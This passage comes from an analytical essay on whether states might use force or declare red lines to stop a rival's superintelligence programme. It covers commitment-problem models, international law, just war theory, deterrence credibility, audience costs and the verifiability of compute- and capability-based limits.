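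The arguments so far concern whether a government should be willing to attack. Two works of political science, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explain why it might attack even if both countries would be better off at peace. A *commitment problem* arises when a state cannot believably promise not to exploit power it gains later.

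Suppose two states disagree about how to divide something worth 100. A war would do 10 in damage to each, and the winner would take everything. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to either. Both would do better to divide the prize, for example 45 to 55.

Now suppose the state offered 45 is in decline, and its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 by next year. The rising state can then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state can get at most 30. Even if the rising state sincerely promises today to hand over 45 next year, it will then have every reason to break the promise, and nobody will be able to enforce it. The declining state can get 40 by attacking now and no more than 30 by waiting, so it attacks.

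If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.35, the rising state would expect 55 from a later war and could concede up to 45. The declining state could then do better by waiting than by attacking, which would give it 40.

To put this generally, let V be the value of the prize, c each side's cost of war, p the declining state's chance of winning now and q its chance later. Attacking now is worth pV − c. Waiting is worth at most qV + c, because the rising state will give up a little extra to save itself the cost of a war. The declining state therefore attacks if

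(p − q) × V > 2c,

or in words, if the fall in its chances multiplied by the value of the prize is greater than the cost of war to both sides together.

| Prize | Cost of war to each side | Chance of winning, now and later | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5, then 0.2 | 40 | 30 | Attack |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5, then 0.35 | 40 | 45 | Wait |
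| 100 | 60 | 0.5, then 0.2 | −10 | 80 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.5, then 0.2 | 440 | 260 | Attack |

Nuclear weapons change the answer by making war more destructive. If each side would lose 60 by fighting and the prize is still worth 100, the declining state never attacks, because even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would lose it only 100, less than the combined losses of 120 from war. If its chance of winning would fall by 0.3, an attack makes sense only when the prize is worth more than 400, so it clearly makes sense at 1,000.

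The last row describes a government that regards nuclear war as a small loss compared with coming second. It values the prize at nearly seventeen times the 60 it would lose in a war. People may see things this way if they expect a rival's superintelligence to bring permanent subjugation, but they will not if they expect a few difficult decades. Much of the disagreement about using force over AI is about the size of V.

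Powell stresses that the dangerous shifts are both large and rapid. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 came in ten yearly steps of 0.03, the weaker state would lose about 3 each year when the prize is 100, well below what both sides together would lose in even the less damaging war. Attacking would therefore never look better than waiting another year. A sudden acceleration from automated AI research could cause the whole fall in a single year.

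The example assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, but an attack on data centres only postpones the shift in power. A government that delayed the shift by three years would then face the same choice again, having already fought one war.

The rising state could also make a concession before it gets stronger. In the first row of the table, the declining state prefers war by a margin of 10, so a concession worth more than 10 to it, delivered this year, would keep the peace. For an AI programme, that might mean a share of the chips, access to the model or foreign inspectors inside the laboratory. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments, though that would come too late for the race to build it.

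Real governments don't know p and q either. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, and that two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. A state could launch a preventive war because it feared a decline that was never going to happen.

The model also doesn't apply to loss of control, because neither side would have a prize to divide. If Beijing and Washington both believed that a project was likely to escape its makers' control, the country running it would have its own reason to stop it. The two might still fight if they disagreed about the danger or couldn't check what the other was doing.

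### Whether an attack would be lawful

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China would each veto an attack on themselves. The other exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI model is not an armed attack.

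Lawyers who accept self-defence against an attack that has not happened yet usually begin with the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned it. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that expects a laboratory to automate its research in six months would not meet that standard, because it has time to deliberate and to choose other means.

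Some lawyers prefer a looser test. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a state should also consider whether it will get another chance to defend itself effectively. This suits the argument about superintelligence, since the fear is that no defence will be possible once the system exists. But Bethlehem's principles still require an attack to be coming. A government would have to show that its rival meant to use superintelligence against it, and a commercial training run is poor evidence of such intent.

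The closest precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, is discouraging. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, though the Council imposed no sanctions. Iraq had at least joined a treaty that forbade it to build nuclear weapons, whereas no treaty forbids any country to build superintelligence.

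A state that used force because it feared losing control probably could not rely on the separate defence of necessity, which sometimes excuses a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of this defence, do not let it excuse a breach of the most basic rules, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

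Espionage and sabotage are easier to defend legally. International law has no general ban on spying. A cyberattack that physically wrecks equipment probably counts as a use of force, but lawyers disagree about one that only corrupts a training run.

Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use, which is a problem for public red lines. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. So if bombing a laboratory would break the Charter, declaring an intention to bomb it probably would too. The draft treaty with the article on "Protective Actions" could solve part of this problem, because countries that signed it would be agreeing to the rules in advance. But the most likely target is a country that refused to sign and so never agreed to them.

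Once fighting begins, the laws of war apply to both sides, regardless of which side was justified in starting it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may hit an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. China has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts a similar rule. A data centre that processes targets for an army would qualify as a military target, but one that trains a commercial chatbot and runs hospital records would normally be civilian. To justify striking the second, an attacker would have to rely on what the model might later do for the rival's armed forces.

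Many data centres serve both military and civilian customers, as Iran said of the Amazon site it attacked in Bahrain. An attacker may treat such a building as a military target, but it must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, including the loss of services they depend on, against the military advantage. If the advantage is an uncertain delay to a system that doesn't exist yet, it is hard to see how much civilian harm it could justify.

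### Whether it would be just

The law could be wrong about a danger its drafters never imagined, so the moral question is worth asking separately. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) permits a state to strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thinks Israel met this standard in June 1967. He rejects wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger, partly because states are always growing stronger or weaker, so hardly any would ever be at peace if such wars were allowed.

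By Walzer's standard, a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence would justify an attack only if there were evidence that Beijing meant to use it for conquest. Because this standard depends on hostile intent, it deals badly with loss of control. A laboratory might be about to kill everyone without intending any harm, and the standard would give other countries little justification for using force to stop it.

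David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) is somewhat more permissive. Luban would allow preventive war against a state that has a record of aggression and is arming for more. He rejects a general right to it, because any two serious rivals could then lawfully attack each other. The United States leads in AI, so if a dangerous lead justified an attack, China could claim the right to attack today.

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose that institutions control the right to use preventive force. A state would have to present its evidence to other countries before attacking, and would face penalties if its case proved wrong. These rules would be valuable for AI, where the case for war would depend on technical forecasts that most ministers cannot check themselves. However, presenting the evidence first would warn the target, and nobody has yet found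 a way to penalise a superpower.

Jeff McMahan holds that a person becomes liable to defensive violence by being responsible for a wrongful threat. On that view, recklessness could be enough, even without malice, so engineers who knowingly ran a grave risk of killing everyone might lose some of their protection. An electrician at the site would not, and neither would patients whose hospital lost its records in the attack or people in either country who died in the retaliation. If the attacking government's own laboratories were running the same risk, its engineers would be as liable as the ones it was bombing.

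## How a clear red line could prevent war

A government willing to use force against a rival's AI programme might not have to if it first declares a red line. This would work only if the rival understands the line, believes the threat and expects peace in return for complying.

### The parts of a red line

Suppose the United States announced, "If a Chinese laboratory uses more than 100,000 advanced chips for research that AI systems carry out by themselves, the United States will destroy the data centres involved. We will not attack any laboratory that stays below this limit." This announcement would have all five parts of a complete red line.

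The *forbidden act* is automated AI research, and the *threshold* of 100,000 chips sets how much of it is allowed. *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) discusses where to set the threshold when states want to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. They could draw the line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice leaves a determined government different ways to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. Red lines for AI would have the same weakness, and it may be much harder to see when a laboratory has crossed one.

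The *response* is to destroy the data centres. A government could threaten sabotage or sanctions instead, or decline to say what it would do.

The *audience* is everyone who has to hear the statement for it to work. That includes the Chinese government, but *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) points out that private companies lead AI development, so a threat may have to deter them too. An engineer who had never heard of the limit could cross it before any Chinese official knew. American voters would also hear the statement, which could make it harder for the president to back down.

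The *assurance* is the promise not to attack laboratories that stay below the limit. Lonergan takes four requirements for deterrence from the economist Thomas Schelling: a clear threat, a penalty that matters to the target, credibility and reassurance.

Reassurance may be the hardest part for strong countries. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) examines why weaker countries refuse the demands of much more powerful ones. A country that gives in once may get a reputation for it and face further demands. The stronger country could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but its military strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much it needs to offer. When Stalin demanded territory from Finland in 1939, the Finns fought rather than hand it over.

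### The argument from clarity

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some wars begin because one side misjudges what the other will fight over.
2. A declared line removes that error.
3. If the rival believes the threat, crossing the line is no longer worth it.
4. Therefore the rival stops short, and there is no war.

Few people dispute that some wars start because one government misjudges what another would fight over. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is a common example, though historians disagree about how badly Saddam Hussein misjudged Washington. But in the model of preventive war, a declining state may attack because it expects to be weaker later, even if both governments know exactly what the other would fight over. A red line doesn't reduce that motive unless it also slows the shift in power.

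The main difficulty is getting the rival to believe the declaration. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why governments can't simply tell each other what they would fight over. Each knows its own resolve better than its rival does, and each has a reason to exaggerate it, because a country that seems willing to fight gets a better deal. Rivals know this and discount what they hear. So a declared red line corrects a rival's misjudgment of what a country would fight over only if something about it makes the rival take it more seriously than ordinary talk.

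Supporters of red lines say that declaring one can help negotiations as well as deter. *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012), written during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, argued that red lines are meant to make diplomacy easier and prevent conflict, and that they do not lead automatically to war.

### What the rival has to believe

Suppose that crossing the line is worth 10 to the rival if nothing happens, but costs it 40 if the other side strikes. Staying below the line is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of a strike, crossing is worth on average

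(1 − p) × 10 − p × 40 = 10 − 50p,

which is positive only if *p* is below 0.2. The rival therefore crosses if it thinks the chance of a strike is less than 20%, and stops if it thinks the chance is greater. The threat doesn't have to be certain, or even likely, to work.

A declaration can change this belief even though some governments bluff. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments that the rival cannot tell apart, 12 would strike if the rival crossed the line, three would intend to strike but would hesitate or fail to notice in time, and 85 would do nothing. If none of them declares a red line, the rival puts the chance of a strike at 12% and crosses.

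Now suppose that all 15 governments that intend to strike declare a red line, and that 35 of the other 85 declare one as a bluff. A rival that hears a declaration knows it faces one of 50 governments, 12 of which would strike. That 24% chance of a strike is enough to keep the rival below the line, although most of the declarations are bluffs. If all 85 had bluffed, the chance would have stayed at 12% and the declaration would have been useless. Since every government that intends to strike declares a line, a rival can also safely ignore any government that hasn't declared one.

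An unpunished crossing weakens the rival's belief that a strike will follow. If a laboratory misleads its own government and crosses the line, and no strike follows, the rival learns that it is not dealing with any of the 12 governments that would have struck. Only three of the other 38 ever intended to strike, so the chance of a strike next time is at most 8%, lower than before the declaration.

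The calculation so far assumes that a rival that complies is safe. If it thinks there is a chance *s* of an attack even if it stays below the line, then staying below is worth −40s instead of 0, and the threat deters it only if

p > 0.2 + 0.8s.

The more a rival doubts that complying will prevent an attack, the less effective the threat is, because the rival has less to lose by crossing the line. For example, if the rival sees a one-in-four chance of being attacked even if it complies, the state that declared the red line has to convince it that crossing carries more than a 40% chance of an attack.

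The rival's gain from crossing the line also matters. If crossing were worth 400 instead of 10, the rival would go ahead unless it thought a strike was more than 91% likely. To bring that figure back to 20%, the declarer would have to threaten a loss of 1,600, and bombing that delays an AI programme by a few years may inflict far less than that. Lonergan makes a similar point: if everyone agrees that superintelligence would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no threat that would dissuade a state from building it.

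### What makes a threat believable

Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash.

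Governments can rarely make it impossible for themselves to back down, but they can make it harder to do nothing. The American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have stopped the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have killed them, and a president could not easily have ignored their deaths. Thomas Schelling described threats that leave something to chance. A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still threaten steps, such as a cyberattack or a naval blockade, that might escalate into one.

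*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat more convincing. Leaders can *tie their hands* by doing something that will hurt them if they later back down, or *sink costs* by spending money now that they won't get back, for instance on mobilising troops.

In an example with invented numbers, a government would lose 20 by letting a rival cross the line and 30 by striking, so it would rather let the rival cross. If its leader publicly threatens to strike, and backing down would add 15 in political damage, the loss from letting the rival cross rises to 35. The leader would then prefer to strike, and a rival that understands this will stop short of the line.

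If the government instead spends 15 on moving bombers into position, that money is gone whether or not it strikes, so it would still rather not strike. The spending can persuade the rival only because a government that didn't intend to strike would be less likely to spend the money.

In Fearon's model, leaders who use either signal never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The risk arises because the rival may cross the line anyway. In the numerical example, a leader who has made the public threat then fights and loses 30, but without the threat would have accepted a loss of 20 to avoid the conflict. Fearon admits that the absence of bluffing is a puzzle, since real leaders sometimes bluff.

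Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that the money spent mobilising troops is a sunk cost, but that mobilising also ties the leader's hands by making victory more likely if war comes. In a model that includes both effects, some leaders bluff.

The example assumes that a strike is only slightly worse for the leader than doing nothing. If the target has nuclear weapons, the harm from a strike might be 500, and backing down would have to do more than 480 in political damage before the leader preferred to strike. Losing an election is nowhere near that bad. A public threat might persuade a leader who was already close to striking, but it won't make an unwilling one risk nuclear war. The rival therefore has to believe that the declarer cares enough about the forbidden act itself to strike over it.

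Researchers have also tested threats on people playing games for money. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on sinking costs, in which players could pay to signal their resolve. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay, but their opponents did not give way as often as those players expected. Quek's later paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types of signal, costs that a state incurs in instalments and costs that it can partly recover later, depending on what it does. All four types could improve credibility when the costs were high, and recoverable costs could do so even when they were low.

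Threats may matter even if they cost nothing to make. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had players defend a position against a series of challengers. Defenders who sent costless threats deterred opponents in the early rounds and became more willing to fight after making the threat. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, explain a similar effect through anger. People who have made a threat expect the other person to comply, so they are angrier if that person doesn't and more willing to punish them at their own expense. Their experiment, in which only some participants could send messages, supported the theory.

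Laboratory experiments in which people lose a few dollars are weak evidence of what a president would do about China. Still, they suggest that making a threat can change the person who makes it, which is useful for deterrence but alarming if the threat fails.

### Whether leaders pay for empty threats

The idea that public threats commit a leader to act depends on *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon proposed in 1994 that these costs give democracies an advantage in crises, because their leaders can lose office and foreign governments know it.

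Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used surveys to test whether presidents lose public support when they back down from a threat. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out, then did nothing. The invaders kept fighting in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Tomz found these audience costs in a wide range of circumstances, and they grew as the president escalated further before backing down.

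Broken promises explain only part of the gap in approval. A president who makes an empty threat has both threatened force and failed to follow through, and voters might dislike either. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the two by adding a case in which the president carries out the threat. They found that voters punish both the threat and the failure to follow through. Disapproval of the threat itself gives the president no reason to carry it out.

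It is also hard to predict how a president would respond to an audience cost of 16 points. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) criticise Tomz for not comparing it with the political cost of going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A president who cares only about approval will still back down if that means losing 16 points and an unpopular war means losing 25.

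Surveys may also exaggerate audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, suspect that a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage often does not. They also cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could say that new information had made it wise to back down.

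Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945. They sorted the American crises by how clear the threat was, surveyed those involving other democracies, and chose cases that should have favored the theory. They found no clear case of a public that opposed using force before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying out the threat, which would have been the clearest evidence of audience costs.

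The cases Snyder and Borghard studied had different outcomes. China stood firm against India in the 1962 war. The United States backed down in the Iran hostage crisis and Britain backed down in the Suez crisis of 1956, but voters punished the US president and not the British government. The Soviet retreat over Cuba seems to support the theory, but Snyder and Borghard think other factors explain it better.

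They give four reasons why audience costs rarely matter. Leaders avoid threats that would leave them no way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech. Voters also worry about their country's honour whether or not the leader has made a threat, just as someone who publicly refuses to play chicken loses face without having threatened anyone. And authoritarian governments do not perceive audience costs in the way the theory requires, partly because people tend to think of an opponent as a single actor and overlook the political pressures on its leader.

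Defenders of the theory can argue that if audience costs work, leaders will only make threats they are prepared to carry out, so historians will seldom see a leader punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes back down, and that we can then see what happens to them.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. He found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that this criticism ignored how much the theory had developed since 1994 and that the evidence in many of the cases was unpersuasive.

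Statistical work has since given the theory more support. Earlier researchers used a country's democracy score as a rough measure of its audience costs, but *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates them separately for each country. In its estimates, countries with higher audience costs are more willing to start disputes, because they can commit to standing firm and so make the other side back down. But higher audience costs also discourage other countries from starting disputes with them, and the estimates suggest that raising these costs would make the world more peaceful.

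Leaders outside democracies might also be punished for backing down. The 2018 study found that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all affect audience costs. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that the theory needs a free press because the public otherwise can't reliably find out whether a leader's foreign policy has failed. That would make Chinese threats less credible than American ones. However, the political scientist Jessica Weeks has argued that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs if other members of the elite can remove them.

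Chinese citizens may also punish empty threats. In survey experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction after their government had explicitly threatened force. But respondents liked vague tough talk even when no action followed. If Chinese politics works this way, a precise red line would bind Beijing more than its usual warnings do, and American officials would be wrong to treat the two alike.

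On this evidence, audience costs probably exist but are too small to make a threat credible if it makes little sense otherwise. Snyder and Borghard also note that studies of audience costs mostly concern threats that leaders make during a crisis. But a president might declare a red line on AI years before a crisis and have left office by the time a laboratory crosses it. Voters would have much less reason to blame a successor for not enforcing it.

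### Clear threats in the debate over AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends escalation ladders, which are series of increasingly severe responses that could run from covert sabotage to attacks on power supplies and data centres. If both governments know the steps, a country that suffers minor sabotage is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war, and it knows that worse will follow if it continues its AI development.

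In TIME, the same strategists write that the United States "must make clear" that it will retaliate against any destabilising AI project by a rival. They want it to expand its cyberattack capacity and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes, so that it would know when to retaliate and be able to do so. Because MAIM is mutual, American laboratories would also have to live with red lines set by Beijing or Moscow.

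"Destabilizing AI project" is too vague to be a clear threshold. MIRI objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear, that governments could not monitor them, and that it is doubtful anyone would believe the threats. Even with an escalation ladder, a rival could still misunderstand what it has to do to avoid escalation.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments should make every effort to show that they would use force to uphold the worldwide ban the two propose, so that nobody miscalculates and makes force necessary. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, they imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom agreeing that their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. They think that if these leaders were "crystal clear" that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives, even a leader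 who disagreed probably wouldn't take the chance.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares a clear red line to law, whose force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People who obey the law can usually expect the police to leave them alone. Similarly, assuring a rival that it won't be attacked if it respects the red line matters as much as the threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares think most governments would not need deterring, because a leader who understood the danger would regard building superintelligence as suicide. The threat of force is meant for a leader who thinks there is a 95% chance of great wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. Such a leader might also assume that other countries were exaggerating their fears and would never go to war over a computer program. If that assumption were wrong, acting on it would be a disastrous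 mistake, which a clear warning might prevent.

This is the case for clear red lines under the best possible conditions, where the threat is sincere, the coalition is far stronger than the country it threatens, and its members accept the same rule themselves. But if the United States and China had both joined such a coalition, the most dangerous confrontation would already be over. A red line that one of them declared against the other would have none of these advantages, and the rival would have more reason to doubt both the threat and the assurance.

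### The case for leaving the line vague

Critics of precise red lines worry that they give permission for everything short of the line. Schelling compared this problem to a child whose parents forbid going into the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and never does anything that quite seems to deserve punishment. A Washington Times article (2020) on American policy towards Iran raised the possibility that a line at the death of American personnel would suggest to Tehran that other provocations could go unchecked. Some specialists also told the newspaper that a country may treat a red line as a dare.

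A precise line can give the rival more or less room than a vague one, depending on where the line is. Suppose a rival can take four steps towards superintelligence, each worth 10 if no strike follows, and a strike would cost it 40. As before, it takes a step only if it thinks the chance of a strike is below 20%.

| Step | Chance of a strike under a vague warning | With a precise line at step 4 | With a precise line at step 2 |
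|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Last step the rival takes | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Compared with the vague warning, the precise line at step 4 lets the rival go one step further, because it now knows it can take step 3 safely, while the precise line at step 2 stops it one step sooner. Yudkowsky favours the earlier kind of line, "drawn sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further AI development can go before disaster.

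The rival may not believe an early red line. Few people would expect the United States to risk nuclear war over a modest advance in AI research. If the rival thinks there is only a 10% chance of a strike at step 2, it will take the step, and if no strike follows, it will have less reason to fear the next one.

Another objection is that a leader who has drawn a precise line may have to choose between an embarrassing retreat and a war that isn't worth fighting. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they don't think the United States should give up red lines altogether. An opinion article in The Hill recommends following the example of President Eisenhower, who faced threats to Taiwan and West Berlin in the 1950s. Eisenhower did not specify which acts would bring which response, and did not rule out nuclear weapons.

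Most leaders seem to share this preference. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the country making it did not already have. Leaders usually left some doubt about what they would do, when, and in response to what. When they issued a clear ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already decided to fight, and sometimes because they wanted an excuse to. Vagueness also let them find out how much the other side cared before they committed themselves.

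Sometimes a government may have no precise intention to announce. Perkovich (2026) points out that leaders who make nuclear threats may not know what they would do, and that senior officials may disagree. A president who has never decided whether a Chinese breakthrough would be worth a war could still publicly set a red line at an exact number of chips, but Beijing would learn nothing from it about what the president would do.

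A government can avoid part of the problem by defining the forbidden act precisely while leaving its response open. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but each member promises only to take "such action as it deems necessary". A red line on AI could likewise state exactly what a laboratory must not do, without specifying whether the response would be sanctions, sabotage or missiles. The rival would know where to stop, and the government could keep its word without bombing anyone.

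Leaving the response unclear weakens the threat. If the rival thinks that a strike and a harmless protest are equally likely responses, it will cross the line unless it is at least 40% sure of getting some response. If the threat could only mean a strike, 20% would be enough to deter it.

A leader can also back down more easily if the rival helps. *Untying Hands* (2021) reports experiments in which the other side reduced the public backlash against backing down by making a counterthreat, offering reassurance or appealing to shared norms. Beijing might, for example, answer an American ultimatum with a promise of inspections, which would let the president call off a strike without looking weak. But if Beijing expects to be able to do this, it has less reason to take the ultimatum seriously.

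None of this helps a government that really would go to war. It doesn't need a way out, and a vague warning may lead the rival to guess wrongly that it can take one more step. If the government would lose 50 by letting the rival cross and 30 by striking, it will strike whether or not it has announced the line, so the announcement doesn't cause a war it would have avoided. The objection about being trapped applies to a government that would lose only 20 by allowing the crossing, and that government would do better to keep quiet or stay vague.

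## Whether a red line in AI development can be defined and observed

A limit of 100,000 chips for automated research is easy to declare, but to enforce it, American officials would have to find out in time to act how many chips a Chinese laboratory was using and whether people or AI systems were doing the research. They could instead draw the line at the amount of computation used in training, the size of a data centre, an ability that a model shows in tests, or use by the armed forces.

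### Four ways a line can fail

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman describes a crisis as a contest in which one side draws red lines and the other looks for ways to gain ground without openly attacking. The usual method is the *fait accompli*, in which a country takes something limited and bets that the other side will accept the loss. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) compares this to grabbing a man's wallet in the hope that he won't attack to get it back.

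In Altman's theory, a red line can have four weaknesses. It is *arbitrary* if it isn't at a natural stopping point, so that a small step past it looks much like the step before. It is *imprecise* if the two sides can disagree about what crosses it, and *incomplete* if the rival can get what it wants by a route the line doesn't cover. It is *unverifiable* if the country that drew it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it.

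Countries seem to look for these gaps. Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in a geographical grey area, either along an unclear border or on an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Seizing islands led to war only once in that period, over the Falklands. But a gap doesn't always protect the country that exploits it. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* gives the example of Kargil in 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied Indian positions without overt force and India started fighting as soon as it found them. These cases concern territory, which is much easier to watch than software.

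### Training compute

A government could forbid training runs that use more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice, would do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the limit in about 29 days.

The operator can read the running total of training compute from its logs. A foreign government watching by satellite would see the building and its power supply but would struggle to tell a training run in its third week from ordinary work for customers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) still considers training compute sensible to monitor for now, because a big run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished. So at best the warning would come a few weeks before the rival had its model.

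A rival could evade the limit without breaking it. It could divide a training run among several companies or countries, each staying below the threshold. It could also improve its algorithms. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run one-ninth the permitted size would produce a model as good as one that had once required a run at the limit. Finally, the rival could do more of the computation after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run.

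### The size of a data centre

A limit on the number of chips at one site is the easiest red line to check from outside. With their cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw about 150 megawatts, and the substations that supply that much power are hard to hide. Construction is slow enough that other governments can notice the site months or years before it trains anything.

In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis favours this sort of early line, drawn at the concentration of compute in data centres or, further back, at the factories that make advanced chips. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. The line would also come rather late. Training a frontier model already takes tens of thousands of chips, so a limit low enough to prevent it would force laboratories in both countries to close sites they are using, and this would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

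Observers also can't tell much about what goes on inside a building from its size. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. The United States has arguably already made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

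A rival could stay within the limit by building several sites of 90,000 chips and connecting them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see much of each other's AI development now because frontier training needs so many chips, but they warn that this could change.

### A dangerous ability

Chips matter only because of the capabilities they make possible, so a government might prefer to forbid the capabilities themselves. According to MIRI, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* describes three critical ones: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A red line could forbid any model that passes a particular test of one of these capabilities.

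If the developer ran the test, it would be the first to know that a model had passed. A foreign government would need a spy in the laboratory or have to wait for the model's release, by which time the developer could have copied the weights.

A laboratory could also cross this line by accident. Abecassis points out that developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model trained to write better code will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Further training and better tools can also give a finished model abilities it lacked when the laboratory tested it. A rival acting in bad faith could exploit this by testing early, declaring the model safe and adding the tools afterwards, or it could skip the test.

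### Fully automated AI research

In an AI Frontiers reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing the research by themselves. Of the proposed red lines, this one is closest to the danger, and it has a natural stopping point, when the research no longer needs people.

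But laboratories approach that moment gradually. AI systems already help with the research, and Abecassis expects the resulting speed-up to increase smoothly. A rival could therefore advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response, which he calls salami slicing.

If AI systems do a share *f* of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half of it doubles the pace, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Real research would speed up less, because experiments still take time and chips. The last few percentage points matter most, and a spy would have great trouble measuring them. A laboratory that kept a few employees to approve experiments would not be fully automated, but it could be moving nearly as fast as one that was.

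A laboratory's employees would know roughly how far its AI development had progressed. An outsider might notice that the laboratory had moved chips from serving customers to its own research, but the laboratory could have other reasons for doing that.

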